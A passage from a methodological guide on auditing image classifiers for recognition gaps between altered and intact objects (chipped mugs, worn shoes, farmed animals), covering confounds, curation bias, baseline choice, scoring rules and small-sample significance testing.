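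A quick check is to crop every picture tightly around the object, though a rectangular crop leaves some background in the corners. Putting every object on the same grey background removes the rest. It is more informative to swap the backgrounds, pasting the chipped mugs onto the intact mugs' backgrounds and vice versa. If the recognition rate is low for mugs shown in the kitchens, whether or not they are chipped, the kitchens are the cause.

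Size and viewpoint can matter as much. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on 17 objects rendered at many angles. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower for unusual angles than for upright objects, similar to the range of the gaps for factory-farmed hens and pigs. When they also changed the objects' size and rotated them around three axes at once, the gap grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points.

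For most of the networks, multiplying the separate accuracies predicted the combined accuracy. Suppose a classifier recognises every mug at normal size and angle, 80% of mugs in extreme close-up and 75% of mugs seen from an odd angle. The prediction for close-ups from an odd angle is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. If people photograph chipped mugs this way and intact mugs at normal size and angle, the tester would find a 40-point gap between the two sets, all of it due to size and angle.

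These losses come from extreme angles. On frames from videos that people took while walking around everyday objects, the networks' accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes. That is still enough to account for a small gap. Viewpoint is a particular problem with mugs because a chip in the rim is easiest to see from above, and Leclerc and colleagues' classifier did worse on views that show the inside of the mug. The tester can scale all objects to the same length in pixels, note the viewpoint of every photograph, and compare chipped with intact mugs only within the same viewpoint.

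Other objects in a picture can trigger a label even when the labelled object is absent. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for such cases in all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 322 in 233 classes. Several classifiers labelled graffiti as "freight car" and bird feeders as "hummingbird", even when bees were sitting on the feeder and "bee" was an available label. A feeder is visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, so an object can have this effect without appearing in most of a class's pictures. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found a similar link between white sharks and the cages that protect divers. They had a program alter a picture of a coral reef until a classifier labelled it "white shark", and the program added a grid of bars but no shark.

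The tester lists what else appears in each set, such as spoons, saucers or coffee, and either removes it or makes it equally common in both. It also helps to run the classifier on pictures of the spoon and saucer alone. If it still outputs "coffee mug", it may have recognised some of the mugs by their saucers.

People overlook watermarks because they have learned to ignore them. Using the same technique of altering pictures, Boreiko and colleagues saw something like text appear whenever the target was "Granny Smith", a green apple. They checked the training photographs for that class and found watermarks on 90 of about 1,300, including 53 from the stock-photo company iStockphoto. They then added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to ImageNet test photographs. ResNet50's precision for "Granny Smith", meaning the share of pictures it labeled "Granny Smith" that actually show the apple,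 fell from 90.3% to 53.2%.

The watermark lowered ResNet50's top-1 accuracy over all classes, not only apples, from 76.0% to 62.3%, partly because its lines resemble things like safety pins. A much stronger network lost only 2.5 points. If the intact mugs come from a stock-photo site and the chipped ones from private blogs, watermarks could hide a real gap in recognition between the two sets by lowering the rate for intact mugs. The tester can discard watermarked pictures, or stamp the same watermark on both sets and see what changes.

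Differences between cameras often have little effect on accuracy, but the tester has to check. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, photographed 172 pieces of household and medical waste with several phones and trained classifiers to sort them into 23 classes. Thirteen classes had pictures from two phones. In 11 of these, accuracy differed by at most 3.6 points between the phones, but for mango peel and potato peel it differed by 9.7 to 27.6 points. The team traced these larger gaps to a few pieces of peel that were hard to recognise, all photographed with the same phone. They might well have blamed the phone if they had not recorded which physical item each photograph showed.

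They also compressed the test images heavily, and separately shrank them to 96 pixels and enlarged them again. Their main score fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. An auditor can run the same test on both image sets. If the score stays the same for the intact mugs but drops a lot for the chipped ones, picture quality is part of the explanation. An image's source includes who took it and why, as well as the camera, so the only real remedy for differences in source is to draw both sets from the same one.

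Editing adds a confound, because the classifier may react to a blurred edge or odd texture left by the edit. The background-pairing study dealt with this by cutting each object out and pasting it back onto its own photograph, which edited the picture but kept its background. It excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such pictures changed by more than 8. Of the 20 classifiers set aside for the final measurements, 2 failed this check on the first set of photographs and 6 on the second. The check compares totals, so new errors can cancel out new successes. A stricter version would count every changed answer. For an edited chip, the equivalent is to have the generative model repaint the same part of the rim as an intact rim. If a classifier also fails on this picture, it is reacting to the repainting.

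### How the curator can create the gap

The person who chooses the pictures can unintentionally produce a gap, for example through the search words they use. Few people write "chipped" under a photograph unless the chip is the point, so a search for that word returns close-ups and dramatic damage but misses the thousands of slightly chipped mugs in ordinary kitchen scenes. Political words may be worse, because people who write "factory farm" under a picture of hens are more likely to be campaigners than farmers, and they probably choose grim pictures.

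Curators' taste also affects which images they select. Someone who has 500 photographs of chipped mugs and needs 100 will tend to pick those with striking chips, because they seem the best examples of the property. For the intact set, they will tend to pick typical mugs. The two sets then differ in how typical the mugs are, as well as in whether they are chipped.

The most serious problem arises when the curator chooses pictures after seeing the model's answers. For example, on the full pool of pictures generated for ImageNet-D, CLIP was right 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 75% on ImageNet, perhaps because a generator tends to draw typical objects. To make the test hard, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures on which a group of four chosen models had failed. On the final 4,835 pictures, a version of CLIP not used in the selection was right 21.9% of the time, 46 points below its score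 on ImageNet. This filter makes sense for finding hard cases, but attributing the 46-point drop to unusual backgrounds and materials would be a serious mistake, because CLIP had coped with nearly all of them in the full pool.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) shows how to limit a milder form of the bias that comes from using a network to choose images. The study compared people with networks on objects shown upright and rotated, without any background, and used one network, EfficientNet, to choose the angles. EfficientNet had recognised 51 of the 96 rotated pictures and failed on the other 45. The study left EfficientNet out of the comparison and reported the results for the 51 separately. The best of the other pure vision networks, SWAG, chose the right one of two labels for 70.1% of all the rotated pictures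 and 82% of those 51.

The 82% is probably too high, because those pictures are easier than average. The 70.1% is probably too low, because EfficientNet lost accuracy on nearly half of the unusual poses in this set, compared with about 14.5% in Abbas and Deny's earlier study. Weighting SWAG's results to match that earlier proportion gives a little under 80%. People with unlimited time scored 98.9%, higher than any of these figures, but the choice of pictures changed the gap by around 10 points.

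Neuhaus and colleagues also selected images by model output. They kept a picture of a bird feeder only if at least two of four classifiers labeled it a hummingbird. Their collection shows, as intended, that a feeder can trigger the label, but because of this selection it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The first remedy is a set of written rules for which pictures to include. Curators should write the rules before they look at any pictures in detail, and make them specific enough that two people would make nearly the same choices. Jahan and colleagues, for example, took 4,981 photographs and report that they removed 821, mainly because the pictures were blurred, too dark or taken by mistake, or because they showed the wrong item. "Too dark" still leaves some room for judgement. If more candidates pass than the test needs, the curator should choose among them at random.

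The curators should also not see the model's answers until the sets are final. If the same people must curate the sets and run the classifier, they can at least publish a dated copy of the finished sets first. In the background-pairing study, a single researcher recorded the choice of backgrounds before scoring the classifiers.

That study also shows why a second, independent image set is useful. The study used half of its 40 classifiers to pick the hardest of 40,320 ways to pair objects with backgrounds. On the photographs used for this choice, the hardest pairing lowered the accuracy of the other classifiers by 7.4 points compared with random pairings. But the hardest of so many pairings will look hard partly by luck, and after an allowance for this the drop could have been as small as 1.3 points. On 1,600 new photographs, which played no part in the choice, the drop was 6.6 points, and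 on a third set it was 7.1. An auditor who tries several properties and reports the one with the largest gap also needs new pictures, because that gap may be large partly by luck.

Finally, people who don't know the test's purpose should look at every picture and say what the object is and whether it has the property. Zhang and colleagues mixed in control questions with known answers to catch careless workers, and accepted a picture if the object could serve as the thing named, even if it looked unusual. For chipped mugs, that wording bears on whether a damaged object still belongs to its class.

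Ollikka and colleagues' participants recognised nearly all the rotated objects when they had unlimited time, but did much worse on them than on upright ones when each picture appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. People checking the sets without a time limit can therefore confirm that every picture shows a mug and still overlook that one set is visually harder. A second check with brief exposures would reveal the difference.

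### A protocol for intact and chipped mugs

Mugs are cheap and easy to damage, so photographing each one before and after damaging it is the best choice for the main test. The following version uses 60 mugs as an example, but the right number depends on how small a gap the team wants to detect.

1. Write the rules and publish them with a date. A chip is a missing piece of rim one to two centimetres wide. The handle must be whole and the mug must still hold coffee. Name the classifiers and their exact versions, and state that the top-1 label decides. "Cup" is a separate ImageNet class, so decide now whether it counts as correct.

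2. Buy 60 intact mugs of different shapes, colours and patterns from several shops, including second-hand ones. Give each mug a number and put a small pencil mark under the base to show where on the rim the chip would go. Run the classifiers on photographs of ten other mugs first. If they recognise hardly any of them, a chip has little room to lower the rate, and the team should choose other classifiers or another object.

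3. Photograph every mug empty and clean, with the marked side towards the camera. Use tape on the table and a tripod to fix three viewpoints: level with the mug, slightly above it, and high enough to show the inside. Use a plain grey background and an ordinary kitchen counter, the same lamps throughout, and two phones. This gives 12 photographs per mug, though 12 pictures of one mug are not worth 12 mugs in the statistics.

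4. Draw lots to choose 30 mugs. Chip these with pliers at the marked place, wearing eye protection, and wipe off the dust. Handle and wipe the other 30 in the same way but leave them intact. Then photograph all 60 again from the same positions, in random order. The unchipped mugs show how much recognition changes merely because the team took the pictures a second time.

5. Ask someone who has not seen any model output to remove blurred or badly placed photographs according to the written rules. Whenever a photograph goes, its partner from the other session goes too. Keep a count of the removals in each group.

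6. Show the photographs to people who don't know the purpose, and ask them to name the object and say whether it is damaged. Each photograph needs five viewers, and no viewer should see the same mug twice. With all 1,440 photographs, this takes 120 people who look at 60 pictures each. Keep a pair only if at least four of the five viewers call the object a mug or cup in both photographs and judge the damage correctly.

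7. Run each classifier once on everything that remains. Take the fall in recognition rate for the chipped mugs and subtract the fall for the unchipped ones. If the first group drops from 80% to 68% and the second from 80% to 77%, the chips account for about 9 points. Report the result separately for each viewpoint, background and phone, list the labels that replaced "coffee mug", and publish all the photographs, including the removed ones.

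8. Ask a second team to repeat the test with its own mugs, room and phones under the same written rules. In the meantime, have people who haven't seen the results collect intact and chipped mugs from the web. If the gap is there in the web photographs but not in either team's own, it probably comes from how people photograph chipped mugs. If the teams find it and the web photographs don't show it, the chips do affect the classifier, but other differences between the web pictures may be hiding the effect.

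## What should a recognition rate be compared with?

Suppose a classifier recognises 55% of the chipped mugs in a curated set. Whether that is low depends on how many of them it would have recognised without the chips, so the auditor needs a second number to compare it with. Validation accuracy is the easiest to get, because it is free and published. According to *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, the timm library's results table alone has 1,556 rows. Anyone who has the validation photographs can also work out a classifier's accuracy on a single class. But different people chose the validation photographs and the chipped mugs in different ways, and that alone can lower the recognition rate more than the chips do.

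### Rebuilding the validation set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much the choice of photographs matters by building a second version of ImageNet's validation set. They searched Flickr, as the original team had, and used pictures uploaded in a similar period. Following instructions close to the original ones, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency.

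The grids also contained some original validation photographs, so the team could measure how often workers picked those. It then drew ten new photographs per class, aiming to match the original selection frequencies, and removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting set of 10,000 photographs is called ImageNetV2.

Classifiers scored roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on new photographs of ordinary things than on the original validation set. The best one fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line fits the results well: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2. A classifier with a validation accuracy of 80% would therefore get about 69% on the new photographs.

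Chance can't explain the drop, since the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about one point. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that developers had tuned their models to the old validation photographs over the years. Such tuning should have made the newest models lose the most.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They drew two more sets from the same candidate pool, with stricter rules about selection frequency, and compared average accuracy on all three with accuracy on the original validation set.

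| How the team chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

The photographs in all three sets are correctly labeled, but top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first set and the last. Two curators' results for intact mugs could differ by as much if one kept only the clearest pictures and the other accepted anything most people would call a mug.

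### A mistake in the matching

The drop on the matched set is puzzling because workers had picked its photographs slightly more often than the originals (73% against 71%). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to the matching itself in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). They compared it to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads, by flipping every coin ten times and keeping only the fair coins that landed heads every time. These fair coins have the same record as the trick coins, but each is still equally likely to land heads or tails on the next flip.

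Something similar happened with the photographs. If seven or eight workers out of ten pick a photograph from the Flickr pool, it is probably a little worse than its score suggests, because the pool contains many poor pictures and some of those get votes by chance. An ImageNet photograph with the same score is probably better, because the original team had already removed most of the poor ones.

Engstrom and colleagues give a simple model of the effect. If n workers judge each photograph, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows the intended distribution of quality, and the rest is no better than the unfiltered pool. The numbers α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. With α = β = 2, the values in their illustration, the share no better than the pool is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

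They then collected new judgments of each photograph from 40 workers. The original photographs now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set scored 4.5 points lower, rather than two points higher as before. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

An auditor who matches pictures of mugs by human ratings can make the same mistake. Suppose web pictures of chipped mugs are generally less clear than those of intact ones, and five people rate each picture for clarity. If the auditor pairs pictures with equal ratings, the pictures of chipped mugs will still be less clear on average, because their ratings are more likely to be too high by chance. New people should rate the finished sets, since the ratings used to choose the pictures can't reveal the problem.

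### Photographs taken at home

Pictures that people take at home for a test are further removed from ImageNet's validation set than ImageNetV2 is, since ImageNetV2 came from Flickr, like much of ImageNet. For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), 5,982 workers photographed household objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly gave them one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. After checks, 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures remained. Almost a quarter of those submitted were photographs of a screen, from workers who didn't have the object. The team removed these partly because models recognise them very easily.

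The objects are mostly centred and in full view, but six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet's, across the 113 classes that the two collections share. Damage to the objects probably does not explain the drop, because the team could not ask workers to damage their belongings. An auditor who compared a model's accuracy on home photographs of chipped mugs with its validation accuracy could therefore find a 40-point gap that the chips did not cause.

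Part of the drop comes from framing. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, points out that ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet photographs show the object among other things. Borji drew a box around the object in 18,574 ObjectNet photographs and ran classifiers on the contents of the box alone. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole photographs. When Borji ran the same code on both whole and cropped photographs, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. The second comparison is fairer because the two teams' software may also have differed in the first.

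Cropping helped especially with bananas, raising accuracy from 26.9% to 70.3%. Accuracy on the cropped photographs was still well below accuracy on ImageNet, and Borji found that many of the photographs are hard even for people.

Validation accuracy can also be too low a baseline, as it was for Hagendorff and colleagues' images of clearly visible free-range animals. Suppose a hypothetical model has a validation accuracy of 75% and recognises 90% of free-range animals and 60% of factory-farmed ones. Its rate for factory-farmed animals is 15 points below validation accuracy but 30 points below its rate for free-range animals. An auditor therefore can't assume that a comparison with validation accuracy will show the full gap.

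### A control set and a harmless property

A better comparison is with a control set that the same people gathered in the same way, such as the intact mugs in a pair of matched sets.

Suppose a classifier's validation accuracy for "coffee mug" is 80%, and it recognises 68% of the intact mugs and 55% of the chipped ones. The naive gap, measured from validation accuracy, is 25 points, and the matched gap, measured from the intact mugs, is 13. The other 12 points are the difference between the validation photographs and the intact mugs, so the chips can't have caused them. Recht and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of about 12 points for an 80% classifier, but it describes accuracy over all classes, and a single class could behave differently.

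A 13-point gap is still hard to judge, because the classifier's recognition rate might differ by a few points between any two sets of mugs that look different. The auditor can check this by repeating the test with a property that has no social meaning, such as blue mugs against white ones. If that gap is 4 points, the gap for chips is about three times as large, and chips probably affect the classifier more than an arbitrary visible change does.

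The 4 points are only for comparison with the 13, and subtracting them would be a mistake. If the chipped and intact sets have the same proportions of blue and white mugs, colour contributes nothing to the gap between the two sets.

A single harmless property is a rather weak basis for comparison, because colour, for example, may happen to matter unusually little for mugs. Testing several properties, such as plain against patterned and tall against short, gives a range of gaps to compare with. It is even better to include a change to the same part of the picture, such as a sticker on the rim about as large as the chip. If the sticker lowers the recognition rate by 12 points, the classifier is probably responding to any interruption of the rim rather than to damage in particular.

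### Controls already in the validation set

An auditor who can't photograph more mugs can use existing annotations for some comparisons. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical ones from its class and ticked which of 16 factors set it apart, such as pose, darker lighting, pattern or another object in the way. The typical photographs were those that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the highest probability. Annotators ticked pose and background for around 80% of photographs, so the main analysis uses only the factor closest to the annotator's written explanation for each photograph.

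Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measure the effect of a factor by its error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all photographs)

A ratio of 1 means that the factor makes no difference. A Vision Transformer with 84% accuracy had its highest ratios, 2.02 to 2.11, for unusual texture, objects partly hidden by another object, and unusual subtypes of a class, such as a different breed. Its error rate on all photographs was 16%, so these ratios imply an error rate of 32% to 34% on photographs with one of these factors. That is 16 to 18 points above the overall rate, a larger gap than the 13 points for chips in the invented example, but hardly anyone would take it as evidence of a social view.

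For the mugs, the same calculation gives 0.45/0.32, or about 1.4, with the intact set as the baseline. With validation accuracy as the baseline, it gives 0.45/0.20, or 2.25, which would make the chips look worse than anything the Vision Transformer did poorly on.

These annotations have limits as controls. With only 50 validation photographs per class, very few mugs will be dark or partly hidden, so an auditor has to pool similar classes. None of the 16 factors covers wear, dirt or damage. Only one person annotated each photograph. Because the photographs weren't matched, those that share a factor may also have other things in common. ImageNet's labels are least accurate for the factors on which models do worst, so some of the models' apparent errors may be labeling errors.

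### What counts as recognised

The size of a gap also depends on the scoring rule. Top-1 scoring, which counts only the model's first answer, tends to give lower recognition rates for photographs that show several things. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) had people identify the objects in 10,000 validation photographs. More than a fifth contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes, and top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower on these. In nearly a third of these multi-object photographs, most annotators chose a different main object from the one in the official label. If the chipped mugs stand on crowded kitchen tables and the intact ones stand alone, top-1 scoring could produce a gap of several points even if the chips have no effect on recognition.

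Top-5 scoring forgives most such confusions, but it is too generous in other cases. Borji notes that ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a classifier that lists all five is marked correct on an image from any of them. Top-5 scoring can also hide a gap between intact and chipped mugs, because a chipped mug whose label ranks fourth counts the same as an intact mug whose label ranks first.

Tsipras and colleagues suggest accepting the label of any object in the photograph. Under this rule, the models did about equally well on photographs with one object and with several. The rule makes sense for judging overall accuracy but not for an audit of mugs, because "plate" is a correct answer for a mug on a plate but doesn't identify the mug. The auditor can count three outcomes separately: the classifier named the mug, named something else in the picture, or named something that isn't there. If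 chips mainly increase the second outcome, clutter is a likely cause, and cropping the pictures will show whether it is.

Some ImageNet classes mean nearly the same thing, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", or "laptop computer" and "notebook computer". Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes that no model they examined could tell apart much better than chance. If an audit of worn laptops accepted only one of the two laptop labels, its recognition rate could partly reflect random choices between them.

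Other classes overlap in one direction only. A "tusker" is any animal with tusks, so Peychev and colleagues accept "tusker" for a photograph of an African elephant, but they don't accept "African elephant" for a photograph labelled "tusker", which might show a boar. They also sorted most of the 1,000 classes into 161 groups, each made up of classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse with one another. These groups are a starting point for a list of acceptable labels, though some are broad, with up to 31 classes.

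Once the list of acceptable labels exists, the auditor can add up their probabilities, as the background-pairing study did. Suppose a classifier shown a mug gives "coffeepot" 0.35, "coffee mug" 0.30 and "cup" 0.25. Its top-1 answer is "coffeepot", but if both "coffee mug" and "cup" are acceptable, their sum of 0.55 is higher and the mug counts as recognised. The result is worth reporting both for "coffee mug" alone and for the full list. If the gap between intact and chipped mugs is 13 points when only "coffee mug" counts and 3 points when "cup" counts too, the chips mostly make the classifier switch from "coffee mug" to "cup", which is little evidence of how it treats damaged things.

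Counting right and wrong answers also discards the classifier's confidence. An auditor can keep this information by comparing confidence scores, as the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* does. If a chip in the mug lowers the probability of "coffee mug" from 0.95 to 0.55, the top-1 label stays the same, but a drop from 0.36 to 0.34 can change it. The average change in score would reveal the larger drop, which the recognition rate misses. But the probabilities add up to 1, so the score for "coffee mug" also falls when a spoon in the image raises the probability of "spoon". A drop that never changes a label also matters little to someone who only sees the labels.

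Gaps are hard to compare between classifiers that start from very different recognition rates. There is a ceiling effect if a classifier recognises nearly every intact mug, because chipped mugs have to be much harder to recognise before it misses many of them. The rendered mug is an example of the opposite, a floor effect, because ResNet-18 rarely recognised it to begin with.

A simple model from Recht and colleagues, which they offer as an illustration and not as the true explanation of their results, can put numbers on this. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the photographs follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

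Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose chips make the photographs harder by enough to lower the number inside Φ by 0.34. A classifier that recognises 68% of intact mugs then recognises 55% of chipped ones, a gap of 13 points. One that recognises 95% of intact mugs falls to about 90%, and one that recognises 5% falls to about 2%. The gaps are 13, 5 and 3 points, although the chips add the same difficulty each time.

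The Vision Transformer's smaller gap for hens and pigs may partly be a ceiling effect, since it also did best on the free-range animals. An auditor comparing classifiers should choose a control set that all of them recognise at a middling rate, or at least compare gaps only between classifiers with similar control rates.

### When the altered thing may no longer belong to the class

The hardest pictures to score are those of mugs so damaged that people disagree about whether they are still mugs.

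Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues found this problem in ordinary validation photographs in *When does dough become a bagel?* The title refers to a picture of an unbaked bagel, officially labelled "dough", that a model called "bagel". A panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a very large Vision Transformer made on 20,000 validation photographs, and found that about 44% were correct, unclear or due to a bad label. Of the remaining errors, about 40% would be obvious to anyone who understood the classes, and 7.9% involved an unusual member of a class, such as a stove that the model took for a hamper.

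When panelists disagreed about a case, they discussed it and then took a majority vote. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements reflect the panelists' own worldview. To limit this, they used the validation photographs to set the boundaries of each class, even when the panelists would have drawn them elsewhere.

Defining a class by its examples in ImageNet is reasonable for checking ImageNet's labels, but it would be circular in an audit. If the validation set contains no badly chipped mugs, the rule implies that a badly chipped mug is not a "coffee mug" and that the classifier is right to reject it. The audit is meant to test that boundary, so it needs judgements from people who haven't studied ImageNet's examples.

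People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. ImageNet's workers judged one label at a time. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated this with several possible labels for each photograph, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of photographs. Workers accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose among them for the main object. People shown a handle and two shards might well say yes to "Is there a coffee mug here?", so it is probably better to let them choose between "coffee mug", "bowl", "broken pottery" and "something else".

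With these answers, the auditor can sort the pictures before comparing rates. Suppose that five people judge each of 100 chipped mugs, and the classifier recognises 55 of them as before. The results might look like this:

| How many of the five call it a mug | Pictures | Recognised by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 80 | 50 |
| Two or three | 15 | 5 |
| None or one | 5 | 0 |

For the 80 pictures that clearly show a mug, the recognition rate is 62.5%. If all the intact mugs pass the same check, their rate stays at 68%, and the gap between the two groups shrinks from 13 points to 5.5. More than half of the original gap therefore came from 20 pictures that people doubted or rejected. With only five answers per picture, some doubtful mugs will get into the top group by luck, as poor photographs did in ImageNetV2. Having a second group of viewers check the pictures can show how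 many did.

The classifier was right to reject the five pictures in the last row. The 15 in the middle row have no correct answer, so they can't show that the classifier made errors, but they can show whether it draws the line where people do. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* uses duck-rabbit pictures for the same purpose. If people choose "coffee mug" for the doubtful pictures half the time and the classifier does so for 5 of the 15, it seems stricter than people about what counts as a mug, though 15 pictures are far too few to be confident.

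## How many images are needed, and which significance test fits?

Suppose a classifier recognises 12 of an auditor's 20 photographs of worn running shoes, or 60%, while its validation accuracy for "running shoe" is 80%. Another 20 photographs would probably have given a slightly different rate, so the auditor has to work out whether the shortfall could be due to chance and, if so, how many more photographs are needed to tell.

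Most recent advice on sample size and significance tests comes from people who evaluate language models, who also often score right-or-wrong answers to a small number of test items. The field needs this advice. Only 16% of over 400 papers on AI benchmarks report any statistics, according to a finding cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

### Twelve worn shoes out of twenty

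The simplest test starts from the assumption that the classifier recognises worn shoes 80% of the time, the same rate as for the validation photographs. The probability of exactly k successes in 20 is then C(20, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k shoes from 20. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 12 gives about 0.03, the probability of a result at least this low if the assumption is true. This is the p-value of a one-sided binomial test. By convention, researchers call a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant. A one-sided test is fair only if the auditor decided beforehand to look only for a shortfall. The two-sided version, which also counts surprisingly high results, gives 0.04.

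A p-value doesn't show how large the shortfall is, so the auditor should also report a confidence interval. The textbook 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of images. Here it runs from 38.5% to 81.5%. That includes 80%, which seems to contradict the test. The Wilson interval does not have this problem:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

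Wilson's interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The textbook formula estimates random scatter from the observed 60%, while Wilson's checks each possible true rate using the scatter that rate would produce. The two intervals differ most when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If the classifier had recognised all 20 shoes, the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though 20 shoes can't prove that it never fails. Wilson's would run from 84% to 100%.

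*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends textbook confidence intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many evaluations are too small for this approach. In its simulations with 100 items, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. It recommends Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The two positions are compatible, since Miller's examples mostly have thousands of questions, but curated image sets are usually closer in size to the evaluations Bowyer and colleagues warn about.

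They also advise against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing thousands of new samples from the existing results. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) still describes it as a common way to calculate intervals. Arawjo's simulations support the warning for samples under 100. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items, a minimum that a set of 20 shoes only just exceeds.

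### Sixteen new shoes out of twenty

Because validation accuracy is a poor comparison, the auditor also photographs 20 new running shoes in the same way. The classifier recognises 16 of them, again 80%, so the gap is still 20 points, but it is no longer statistically significant.

The usual test for two small sets is Fisher's exact test. The classifier recognised 28 of the 40 shoes. If wear made no difference, those 28 successes would be spread over the two sets at random, and the worn set would have 12 or fewer of them about 15% of the time. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30.

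The same 12 successes pass the binomial test and fail Fisher's mainly because the binomial test treats 80% as exact. Fisher's test treats it as an estimate from 20 new shoes, with a Wilson interval of 58% to 92%, and so allows for chance in both the new and the worn results. Part of the difference between 0.03 and 0.30 arises because the binomial test was one-sided and Fisher's was two-sided, but even the one-sided Fisher result, 0.15, is far from significant. Bowyer and colleagues add that Fisher's test is overly cautious with small samples.

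The 80% is itself an estimate. With 50 validation photographs per class, the classifier's score for "running shoe" must have been 40 out of 50, which has a Wilson interval from 67% to 89%. If the auditor enters 40 out of 50 in Fisher's test, the one-sided p-value for the worn shoes is about 0.08. The earlier result looked significant only because the test treated 80% as exact, even before considering how the validation photographs differ.

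Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison for small sets. It starts by treating every recognition rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For these shoes, it gives a probability of about 91% that the classifier recognises new running shoes more often than worn ones. That fairly describes the evidence, which suggests a real gap but doesn't establish one. It is also easier to understand than a p-value of 0.30, which people often misread as a 30% probability that there is no gap.

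### How many shoes would be enough?

An auditor should do this calculation before collecting any pictures. It needs the two recognition rates that the test should be able to tell apart, p₁ and p₂, and the power, which is the probability of a significant result if those are the true rates. A common choice is 80% power. The number of images per set is then roughly

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

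where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For 80% against 60%, the result is about 82 images per set. The table gives other cases, with approximate figures for Fisher's more cautious test.

| New shoes recognised | Worn shoes recognised | Images per set | With Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| 80% | 60% | 82 | 91 |
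| 80% | 65% | 138 | 151 |
| 80% | 70% | 294 | 313 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,094 | 1,134 |

Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of images needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap. With 20 shoes per set, the auditor had at best a 28% chance of detecting a true drop from 80% to 60%. For an 80% chance of detection, the true rate for worn shoes would have had to be about 38%.

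Sets of 100 images, the size Hagendorff and colleagues used for hens and pigs, can detect a drop from 80% to about 62%. That is enough for most of the gaps they found, but not for the 13-point gap between intact and chipped mugs (68% and 55%) in the earlier invented example. With 100 mugs in each set, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.08 for that gap, and detecting it reliably would take about 219 mugs per set. The 5.5-point gap that remained after people had checked the pictures would take nearly 1,200 per set.

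### The same shoes before and after

It takes fewer shoes if the auditor photographs each one twice. Suppose the auditor photographs 60 running shoes when they are new and again after a year of running, with these results:

| | Recognised when worn | Missed when worn |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised when new | 36 | 12 |
| Missed when new | 3 | 9 |

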